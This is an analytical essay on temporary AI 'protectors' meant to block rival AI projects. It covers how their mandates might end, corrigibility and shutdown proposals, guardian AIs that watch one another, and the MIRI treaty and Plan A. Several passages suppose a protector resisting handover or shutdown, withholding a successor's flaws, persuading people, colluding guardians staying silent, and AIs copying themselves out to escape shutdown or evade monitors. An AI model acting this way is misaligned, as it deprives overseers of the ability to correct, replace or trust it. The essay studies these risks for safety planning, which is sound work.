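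The two rules are consistent if handing over counts as one of the nanny's goals, because a suitable successor then helps it meet its goals rather than threatening them. But the nanny still has to know which of many projects would produce one. Until the handover, any AI more intelligent than the nanny could also overthrow it, so the nanny has good reason to block all such AIs and build a successor it can trust. Goertzel forbids the nanny only from changing its own intelligence *rapidly*, so it could improve slowly for two centuries and then hand over to a more intelligent copy of itself without breaking the rule.

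Ranking one duty above the other doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the makers score the protector one point for every year in which no unsafe AI gets loose. If years after the handover don't count, the protector scores less by giving up the job. If they do count, it will hand over only to an AI that it expects to guard better than it can. A protector that puts its own yearly risk of failure at 0.1 per cent and the successor's at 0.2 per cent will refuse, even if everyone on Earth would accept the extra risk in return for their freedom. If the makers added a large bonus for handing over, the protector would try to persuade people that even an unready successor was ready.

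The makers could instead try to make the protector indifferent:

score if it hands over = points so far + points it would have expected if it had stayed

A protector AI that is indifferent to being replaced gains nothing by delaying or hurrying the handover. But *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* warns that techniques for making an AI indifferent remove only some of its reasons to resist shutdown, and that they don't make it honest or ensure that any AIs it creates will share its indifference. Although an indifferent protector would have no reason to lie about its successor, it might not mention a fatal flaw, because it would have no reason to do that either. It might also build a network of inspection systems that resisted the handover even after the protector had stepped down.

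*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for turning any goal into one that allows updates. It discusses established requirements that an AI should shut down when somebody presses its shutdown button, neither prevent nor cause the pressing, and make sure that any agents it creates behave the same way. Two further requirements have to come from the original goal: the AI should keep people well enough informed to know when to shut it down, and the shutdown itself should do no harm. Both matter more for a protector than for most AIs, because people will depend on it for their knowledge of the danger and a gap in protection could kill them.

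*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the rule against causing a shutdown, because it may be good for an AI to encourage people to switch it off if its own actions would lead to catastrophe. It also requires the AI to accept shutdown only in specified circumstances. A natural exception for a protector would be while it is fighting off an attack, but this is dangerous because a protector that looks hard enough can always find an attack. Somebody must be able to confirm the attack without relying on the protector's word.

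For both of the nanny's duties to hold, its goals would have to include something like the following:

- The ban covers unlicensed AI. A named human authority may license projects to develop a successor in sealed facilities, and the protector guards those projects against theft and escape.
- The human authority chooses the successor, which doesn't have to be more intelligent than the protector or even an AI.
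- The protector must report everything it knows about the successor's faults. It may delay a handover once, for a fixed time, but it can't veto one.
- It keeps blocking everybody else's unlicensed AI until the successor has taken over. After that it doesn't try to regain control.
- Every system that the protector builds or upgrades has the same duties.

The hardest rule to settle is whether the protector can refuse an order to hand over. If it can't, anyone who captures the human authority can give that order. But a protector that can refuse any order it thinks illegitimate decides how long its own mandate lasts. Allowing it a single delay of, say, six months would give people time to object to a coup, but wouldn't help if the plotters could hold on for longer than that.

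The licensed project would also be a weak point, because the protector would have to contain an AI cleverer than itself throughout the tests. People could transfer control in stages, perhaps giving the successor one country's data centres to guard while the protector could still take them back. In the last stage, the protector would give up the power to undo the handover. The successor would know when that happened, so its good behaviour in the earlier stages might not last.

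### An AI that acts once

An AI that performs a single act and then switches itself off avoids all this, because it is gone before anybody builds a successor. But it also can't fix problems that arise afterward. If it destroyed the world's most advanced chip factories and somebody later found a way to train dangerous AI on older chips, it could not respond. It would have had to foresee that problem, and every other one, before it acted. A protector that stays can correct its mistakes, but it needs operators, a lasting definition of unsafe AI, and some way to end its mandate.

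This difficulty underlies Wei Dai's doubt, in *AI Safety "Success Stories"*, about what would keep the world safe after the pivotal tool had acted, while people were still working on alignment. The tool remains available but waits for further instructions, so it can repair the damage only if its operators notice in time and agree on an order.

The AI could leave behind something simpler for people to maintain, such as a network of chip monitors run by a treaty organisation. Without the AI's help, people would have to keep up with new ways of building AI, which might be feasible for ten years but much harder for fifty. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Wei Dai's post, thought the world might not need very strong coordination if safe, limited AIs turned out to be as competitive as dangerous ones. Few people would then have much to gain by building a dangerous one, though someone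 might still do so by mistake or to cause harm.

A third possibility is to switch the AI off but keep a sealed copy that several governments must unlock together. If the safeguards the AI left behind had a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, they would have only a 55 per cent chance of lasting 30 years. A sealed copy that could repair nine out of ten failures would raise this to about 94 per cent. That assumes the governments agree quickly enough, and that the old AI can still defeat any dangerous AI that has emerged. Keeping a copy also means that the mandate hasn't really ended, since the governments can bring the AI back whenever they agree to.

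### Rivals on the inside

Stopping every rival project might not give people much time to think. Thomas Cederborg (2024), in *Shutting down all competing AI projects*, argues that even if the AI removed all outside rivals permanently, the people in charge might rush to launch a sovereign AI because they were competing with one another. He calls this internal time pressure.

His main example starts from very generous assumptions. A team of researchers has been making its members smarter, testing each new version of the method on only a quarter of them in case of side effects. The team builds a limited AI that copies their minds into a computer and gives them unlimited time. The AI permanently removes the threat from competing projects, keeps everyone calm and sane, and guarantees that any sovereign AI they launch will pursue exactly the goal they choose. A majority can vote to launch one,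 or to take away the votes of members whom the method has harmed. A proposal for the sovereign's goal is already popular, and nobody has found a serious fault in it, but the team plans to study it at leisure.

Then the newest generation of researchers realise that the latest version of the method has changed their values. If the others find out, they may take away the newcomers' votes, and the newcomers will have no say in the details of the sovereign AI, such as who can veto its plans at the last moment. Their best chance of protecting what they now care about is to get the popular proposal launched before the others find out. They make up a quarter of the team, so they need to persuade just over a third of the others. They are the most advanced minds available and probably very persuasive. They can even use true arguments, for example that the limited AI might be manipulating everyone,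 or that the next generation might have even stranger values.

If the proposal has a hidden flaw, nobody will have found it in time. Cederborg gives a real example of a flaw that went unnoticed for years, even though the proposal containing it was fairly prominent. Parliamentarian CEV, a published version of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, turned out to give extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and the more harm they wanted to do, the more influence they got. Cederborg thinks a sovereign AI with this goal would be far worse than extinction. He also doubts that researchers who are good at making an AI pursue a goal will be good at judging the goal, just as engineers who can put a man on the moon may be poor at predicting how that will affect society.

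In his second example, a large population of ordinary people, rather than uploaded minds, controls the limited AI, which will permit a sovereign AI only if two-thirds of them vote for it in a referendum. A large enough majority favours one proposal, but a minority with different values grows every year. If support starts at 70 per cent and falls by half a point a year, the majority has less than seven years before it can no longer launch the sovereign AI, even though the limited AI's protection would last for ever.

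The second example is more plausible but puts less pressure on the majority than Cederborg suggests. Once the majority's support falls below two-thirds, it can no longer launch its own sovereign AI, but neither can the minority. Growing by half a percentage point a year, the minority would need about 73 years to go from 30 per cent to two-thirds. For most of that time neither side could act alone, and they might look for a proposal that both could accept. A simple majority rule would leave no such gap, so a high threshold gives people time as well as making a hasty launch harder.

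In the first example, the newcomers' decision depends heavily on how likely they think a hidden flaw is. Suppose they give a score of 100 to a future they help to design, 60 to one the others design, and −1,000 to a terrible future caused by a hidden flaw. If they put the chance of such a flaw at 1 per cent, a quick launch scores 89 on average, so they will rush. At 5 per cent it scores 45, so they will wait. Since nobody has found anything wrong with a well-known proposal, they might well settle on 1 per cent. This supports Cederborg's practical conclusion that people should start looking for flaws in such goals now, when finding one could still change somebody's mind. He knows of no research project dedicated to this.

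His example generously assumes that the limited AI removes any worry that a hastily built sovereign AI might not pursue the chosen goal at all. Real researchers would have that worry, and it would give them a strong reason to wait, so the assumption makes a rush more likely. The limited AI's makers could program it to refuse any launch for the first fifty years, so that nobody could gain by calling an early vote, but the newcomers might then put their effort into hiding what had happened to them. It would probably help more to guarantee that anyone who lost a vote would keep some protection for the things they cared about. If the newcomers expected a future designed by the others to score 95 rather than 60, they would have no reason to rush even at a 1 per cent risk.

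The replies to Cederborg's post hardly addressed its argument. The commenter johnswentworth objected that an act that doesn't provide ample time isn't a pivotal act, the term Cederborg had used in his original title. Martin Randall replied that it could be under Arbital's definition. Another commenter suggested that nobody may be able to tell in advance whether an act will be pivotal. That is a problem if the AI switches itself off after one act, because its makers may find out only later whether the act was enough.

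Cederborg added a milder scenario in which the United Nations Security Council authorises the protector, a worldwide electorate chooses the sovereign's goal, and only one of the many proposals has a flaw. An AI with that goal would make people very happy but gently persuade them, over a few dozen generations, to let humanity die out. The protector can't help anyone find the flaw, because its maker limited it to a few well-defined tasks and told it not to discuss the choice of goals. A narrow mandate may keep a protector from interfering in that choice, but it also deprives people of their best adviser.

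### How long people would need

Proposed lengths for the stable period range from years to centuries. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a plan in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year. Scher and colleagues want to prepare for a halt lasting decades. They accept that a pause of about five years might greatly reduce the risk, but think it might not be enough, and they point out that leaders who have prepared for a long halt can still choose a shorter one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for a moratorium that lasts as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries".

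People disagree about how long a temporary mandate should last partly because they expect the time to be used for different things. Checking that an AI follows instructions might take a few years. Deciding what a sovereign AI should value could take much longer, and the philosophers Will MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed a "long reflection" for such questions. Some people think the decision would require decades of experience with working AGI and the equivalent of centuries of research into how moral reasoning works. Others expect AI to speed up that research so much that it will either succeed soon or not at all.

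The time might not be peaceful either. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the cautious decade in the AI Futures plan is meant to solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. But economic growth would still roughly double every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Voters would have to think about humanity's long-run goals while living through a bigger economic upheaval than any before it.

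The period also can't last longer than whatever protects it. *A short summary of AI 2040* gives this as the main reason the plan doesn't stop AI development completely. Treaties don't last for ever, and the START treaties collapsed after about thirty years. If a halt collapsed too, the race would begin again, so it may be better to build superintelligence sooner under good conditions than later in chaos. Scher and colleagues, who favour a much longer halt, also expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

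A simple calculation shows how much the answer depends on the strength of the protection. Suppose a careful launch today has a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster, and research removes a share r of the remaining risk each year. The protection has a chance c of collapsing in any year, which would set off a race with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If p is the present risk of a careful launch, waiting one more year changes the chance of disaster from p to (1 − c)(1 − r)p + 0.6c. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as p is above

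p* = 0.6c / (r + c − rc)

| Yearly fall in the launch risk (r) | Yearly chance that protection collapses (c) | Best time to launch | Risk at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | After 12 years | 14% |
| 10% | 0.3% | After 32 years | 2% |
| 1% | 3% | After 10 years | 45% |
| 1% | 0.1% | After about 220 years | 5% |

People should wait roughly a decade, as the AI Futures Project proposes, if research is fast and the protection is about as durable as the START treaties. Waiting Goertzel's two centuries makes sense only if research is very slow and the protector almost never fails. In the third row, people should launch after ten years even though the risk is still 45 per cent, because the protection is too fragile to justify waiting longer. The calculation leaves out everyone who dies of disease or old age during the wait. Counting them, as Bostrom does, would shorten all of the waits.

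### Powers that outlast their purpose

A temporary protector may also become permanent. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse parts of their treaty, including the central control of AI chips and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company may build superintelligence and leave between one and ten people in control of it. They also suggest safeguards such as shared control between countries, narrowly defined powers and openness about their use. The comparison is a good argument for starting the halt, but it gives no reason to expect officials to give up these powers afterwards. Someone could always argue for extending the halt by a few more years because a future AI might be dangerous.

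The treaties Finke studied give little sign of this danger, but they are a poor guide to how easily people could retire a protector. Arms control agreements have more often ended too early. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, although it had no end date, and Japan gave notice to end the Washington Naval Treaty, which had limited the size of warships. North Korea said in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. All three countries could leave because they still had their own armies and factories. A protector strong enough to stop every government from building dangerous AI might also be strong enough to stop them from ending its mandate.

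Ending the mandate gradually could reduce the risk. Finke imagines governments raising the legal limit on computing power each time they meet a condition, until the last increases effectively end the agreement. A protector's mandate could shrink in the same way. The protector might first stop inspecting small data centres, then large ones, and keep only the power to stop an AI that had already escaped. If something went wrong after one of these steps, people could reverse it while the protector still existed. They would also learn early whether the protector gives up power when they tell it to.

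## Does one AI have to hold the mandate?

Retiring a protector is hard mainly because it is stronger than anyone who might want to retire it. People could avoid building anything so strong by splitting the job among several AIs, or by leaving it to governments and using AI only to help them. The mandate would then be easier to revise, and the AIs could have simpler goals. But people would lose the main attraction of a single protector, which is its ability to see everything and act immediately.

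### Planning to act alone

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that no AI weak enough to be harmless could stop every other AI project. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), he concludes that no company should plan to stop the other projects on its own.

His objection concerns the years before the act. Once rivals learn that a laboratory intends to burn everyone else's GPUs, they will fear that it may destroy the world by mistake, and will rush to carry out their own pivotal act first. The laboratory would also have to hire people willing to break property laws and ignore national borders. Its chief executive could hardly trust them, because one of them might steal the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company for the greater good. An end date would do little about these problems, since rivals who expect to lose their chips next year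 won't be much reassured by a promise that the protector will stop in ten years.

Defenders of pivotal acts reply that companies already have plenty of reasons to race, so one more makes little difference. One defender thought a company acting alone was many times likelier to succeed than the world's governments acting together, even allowing for rivals' reactions, but offered no calculation. The company's next step is also unclear. Every government would treat it as an enemy, and people would start rebuilding the chip factories. To make the act last, the company's AI would have to hold off armies, and the company would become a kind of world government. An AI that could do all that safely would not be the limited tool that defenders hoped for.

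### An immune system with many builders

Critch still wants the world to change course, but through the work of many institutions. His example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become far more secure, and a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses would disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if many states and companies each did a part, such as designing the emitters or installing them in one country. He thinks the process would be safer, because the world would change piece by piece, and easier, because nobody would have to alarm everyone else or hire people who think like villains. He doesn't insist that this system would be enough.

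Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening than his own only because it was vague. He said somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world, and asked what violence they would use against countries that refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such plans are. His demand for detail is fair, because a country that can keep the emitters off its territory can shelter a dangerous project, and a coalition that overrides its refusal needs much of the power that Critch hoped to avoid.

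Another reader, who knew about computer security, explained that people can already build machines that are practically impossible to hack, for instance by putting their programs in read-only memory and having three separate computers compare results. A pulse emitter could work that way, but the software that decides whether a computer is running a rogue AI probably couldn't, because it has to take in vast amounts of data and accept regular updates. A different reader argued that anything so flexible is open to attack. A rogue AI could stop the alarm from going off while it shielded its computers from the pulses. The security expert also believed that non-nuclear pulse weapons still use explosive warheads, so a false alarm might cause a missile strike, possibly on another country.

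The emitters could therefore stay in place for decades while people kept revising the software that aims them. No AI in the system would need a goal beyond its current task. But governments would have to keep agreeing to take part. Suppose 40 countries each run a piece of the system, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of abandoning it. The chance that all 40 are still taking part after ten years is less than 2 per cent. A country with no chips could leave harmlessly, but if a country with chips left, a dangerous project might be able to operate there.

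Sceptics also doubted that governments would act in time. They pointed out that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, even though its danger is easier to understand than AI's and much less money is at stake. Critch expects AI companies to develop alarming abilities before they reach AGI, and thinks they could demonstrate these to influential outsiders, who would then help regulate AI. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 was an unplanned demonstration of this kind, but governments have not yet agreed on joint limits.

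### Systems that warn people

Some parts of such a network might only raise the alarm. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) uses the term "existential safety system" for a fairly autonomous unit of people, machines or both that works mainly to protect the world from threats to human survival. One such system might warn human authorities when it sees signs that some group could soon easily build a destructive technology. Others might forecast hazardous inventions or catastrophic conflicts between states, companies and AI systems, and warn the authorities about them. Another might help issue shutdown commands, so that people could quickly switch off and investigate an automated system that had become dangerous.

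A system that only warns people has to be accurate, but it doesn't need a goal about how the world should turn out. Its makers can replace it every year without a dangerous handover, because it has no power to give up. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary investigation. But nothing happens until somebody reads the warning, believes it and has the means to act on it.

Shutdown commands are harder to get right, especially when they apply to many AIs at once. Critch and Krueger compare this to a hospital, where one doctor can safely take a sick day but not all the doctors can take the same day off. Shutting down only some of the AIs may also be dangerous, just as taking off is normally safe for a pilot but not when every air traffic controller is on strike. And an AI might send a copy of its code to another AI just before it switches off, in which case it isn't clear that it has been shut down.

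Critch and Krueger suggest that each member of a diverse committee could have the authority to start a shutdown, so that a reckless majority could not prevent one. This works well only if needless shutdowns do little harm. If each of ten members independently has a 2 per cent chance per year of ordering a needless shutdown, the chance of at least one in any given year is about 18 per cent.

Even a system that only gives warnings could be hard to retire, because people may come to depend on it. Critch and Krueger say its great value is that it would make other activities safe to pursue on a large scale. Suppose companies train very powerful AIs because a good monitor is watching for trouble. After ten years, nobody can safely switch off the monitor without first stopping the companies, and the companies will lobby to keep it. The monitor's mandate could become permanent even if no AI sought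 power. Disagreement over control could also prevent people from building such a system. Anyone who ran it could misuse it, so many countries would demand a share in governing it. If they couldn't agree, people would have to accept more danger or give up activities that were unsafe without it.

### Guardians that watch one another

Some dangers may develop too fast for a warning to help, so people may still want AIs that can act. They could appoint several guardians to avoid trusting any single one, with each watching the others as well as the outside world. How well this works depends largely on how many guardians must agree before they act. Suppose there are three, and each independently misses 5 per cent of dangerous projects and wrongly condemns 5 per cent of harmless ones.

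| Rule | Dangerous projects missed | Harmless projects stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one guardian may act | About 0.01% | 14% |
| Two must agree | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 14% | About 0.01% |

Letting any one guardian act alone protects people best against rogue AI but least against the guardians themselves. People could set different rules for different steps. For example, any guardian might be allowed to freeze a project for a week, while destroying its chips would require all three guardians and a human authority to agree.

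As with copies of one AI that vote, the figures get much worse if the guardians share a flaw. If one disguise fools all three in 1 per cent of cases, the first rule misses about 1 per cent of dangerous projects, roughly 80 times as many as before. To be independent, guardians would need different developers, designs, training data, hardware and governments. They would also need separate sources of information, because three honest guardians that rely on the same hacked satellite feed will make the same mistake. Today's leading models are much less varied, because their developers use similar methods and much of the same training text.

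The guardians must also be about equally strong, or the strongest can ignore the rest. This conflicts with independence, because the easiest way to keep them equal is for their developers to share methods. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's plan for reaching superintelligence in 2040, has this problem. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that companies would have to publish how they train their AIs, and independently trained AIs would monitor one another. Publication should help outsiders find flaws, but companies that can read one another's methods will probably copy the most successful one, along with any flaw nobody has found.

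Guardians might also see one another's misconduct and keep quiet. Suppose five guardians could all gain by seizing power together, and each has a 30 per cent chance of reporting the plot. If they decide independently, there is a 17 per cent chance that nobody reports it. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 70 per cent. People could try to keep the guardians from communicating in secret, but OpenAI failed to do this with its test agents before the Hugging Face attack. Human overseers face similar problems. Critch and Krueger list collusion and groupthink among the pitfalls of shared oversight, and warn that institutions that come to depend on one another may fail together.

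If there are several guardians, people can replace them one at a time. If three guardians each serve six years and one retires every two years, protection never lapses and no AI has a mandate longer than six years. The two that remain can watch the newcomer and help remove the old guardian if it refuses to go. Each guardian needs goals only for its own term. People would have to choose the newcomers, though, because guardians that chose their own colleagues could pass on a shared flaw or a secret bargain for centuries.

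### Leaving the job to governments

The most detailed plans of 2025 and 2026 give the mandate to governments. MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 would halt the development of more capable general AI. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would slow that development and use the resulting AIs to solve alignment. Both depend on an agreement between the United States and China.

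| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on AI | No training run above 10²⁴ calculations, and no research that leads towards superintelligence | A ceiling that both countries raise together, then a pause at the level of top human experts |
| Enforcement | Inspectors, intelligence agencies, sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Human auditors, monitoring devices in data centres, and AIs that watch other AIs |
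| What ends it | Agreement that people can develop superintelligence safely | Fully aligned AIs, perhaps around 2040 |
| If a country leaves | It gives 12 months' notice, surrenders its AI chips and remains open to attack | Its rival destroys, or forces it to destroy, the data centres it has built since the deal |

Scher and colleagues explain why a halt has to cover the whole world. If only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up.

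The treaty's limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computing as the treaty would allow for a new model. Training runs above 10²² calculations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need roughly two years to reach the upper limit for a new model.

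Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips, because better algorithms would let a permitted training run produce a more capable AI. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Governments could interview many of these people, track where they worked, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. But a few researchers with ordinary computers might work on a different kind of AI without anyone noticing.

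The treaty has no end date, but each use of force under it has a limited mandate. Any member with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage or bomb the project, but must try gentler methods first if there is time. The member must announce what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and must stop once the threat is over. It may not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. The council of leading states then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

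This seems unlikely to work between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran, the 2025 air strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. Short-notice inspections would require the council's unanimous consent. Since the United States and China would at first be its only members, either could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would then have to rely on its own spies and decide whether to risk a war.

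*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar threat that doesn't depend on a treaty, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The threat could last as long as rivals could carry it out. It might deter one country from pulling ahead, but it would do less to stop several countries from reaching a dangerous level together.

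Some people would object that the MIRI treaty is too lenient, because it lets countries keep their chips and factories so that everyone can keep using today's AI. A country that broke the treaty might then build superintelligence before anyone could stop it. If governments dismantled the chips and factories, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning time as a compromise between safety and what governments might agree to.

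Others argue that a short halt would be enough, because AI could soon do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, since early AGIs may be too weak to solve alignment quickly and stronger ones may be too dangerous to use.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project would take that gamble, but slowly and with strong safeguards. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), though his opinions of it are his own. The United States and China would send all new AI chips to data centres that both could inspect, and would track down about 98.5 per cent of the existing ones. During the early 2030s they would let companies train better AIs under a rising limit. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AIs as capable as the most brilliant humans and set billions of them to work on alignment.

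The AIs would work in sealed data centres with connections so slow that copying one out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would do much of the guarding, watching everything the first group did and reporting anything suspicious to people. The watchers would only have to judge whether the behaviour they saw looked wrong, so they wouldn't need long-run goals. Alexander admits that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan forbids building one until people have solved alignment.

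Alexander wants governments to finish within a decade or two, partly because such deals tend to collapse. Each country must also assume that its rival has hidden the missing 1.5 per cent of the chips and is using them to train a military AI. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project of that size would take more than ten years to give its owner a decisive advantage. Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. But that wouldn't prevent the deal from collapsing, and each extra year would give a secret project more time.

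Plan A relies on the threat of destruction to discourage countries from leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, says in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that if the deal broke down, countries would resume the race with perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. He wants them to destroy whatever they have built since the deal instead. China would therefore build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. The owner would presumably wreck them before that happened, so nobody would have to bomb a nuclear power.

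If the world's computing power had grown a hundredfold, countries would have to destroy 99 per cent of it to get back to where they started. If 5 per cent survived, the new race would begin with five times as much as the old one did. According to *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest of the plan, Thomas Larsen accepts that building the new data centres makes sense only if rapid progress has large benefits, inspectors can verify what the data centres are doing, and the threat to destroy them is reliable. MIRI's treaty has a milder version of the same problem, because it also lets countries keep their AI chips and make new ones, although inspectors would track them.

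A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that limits on data centres won't help if researchers publish a method that produces superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict what AI researchers may publish. Others replied that Plan A does try to slow such research, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. If such a method were known only to the American and Chinese governments, each could also use it without the other finding out. One of the plan's authors was open to stricter rules if governments would support them, and said that Plan S, the project's name for stopping AI progress outright, "might even be better than Plan A".

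The choice between a full stop and Plan A depends largely on how long a deal would last. *Executive summary* recommends a full stop to people who think the deal is stable and that more capable AIs wouldn't help much with safety, and Plan A to those who think the deal is fragile and that such AIs would be both helpful and safe. The authors fear that a full stop would collapse within about a decade. They put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A, their own proposal, at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo thinks adoption would still leave about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe, but he considers every alternative worse.

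Plan A also brings back the permanent protector at the end. Once people are certain that their AIs are fully aligned, perhaps around 2040, they would hand an AI what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents and party leaders would still make everyday policy, but the AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for anyone attempting a coup. It would need sound judgement about legitimate authority for as long as it controlled the missiles. *Executive summary* calls the handover the most speculative part of the plan and says it appears only in an epilogue. Even so, Plan A postpones the problem of giving an AI reliable long-run goals, in the hope that billions of AI researchers will have solved it before the handover.

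### Time to react

Human institutions are slow. Under MIRI's treaty, a country that receives a complaint has five days to explain itself. If the council then calls for an inspection, the country has another 24 hours to let the inspectors in, so the process can take six days even if the council decides at once. Training a leading model takes weeks or months, so six days may be soon enough to prevent a dangerous AI from being built. It would be much too long if the AI had already escaped and was copying itself from computer to computer.

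A mandate held by humans therefore has to start early. Scher and colleagues say that governments must stop development before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would also have to control how people run it, which requires much more intrusive measures. If governments wait, only another AI may be able to respond in time.

Government inspectors couldn't read all the work of a billion AIs, so even Plan A needs AI to find the few cases that people should look at. This gives the watching AIs some power, since people will never see what those AIs fail to report. But people can test them with planted examples, compare their reports and replace them every few months, which wouldn't be possible with a protector that controlled the world's weapons.

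Under a treaty, governments could also change their minds. If its definition of unsafe AI turned out to be wrong in 2035, they could rewrite it without having to persuade or defeat a machine. But they could also abandon the treaty for bad reasons. Alexander notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and a new president who thought AI was about to win a war could end a treaty on AI just as quickly. A single protector with an indefinite mandate would prevent such a withdrawal, but it would also prevent governments from correcting the definition.
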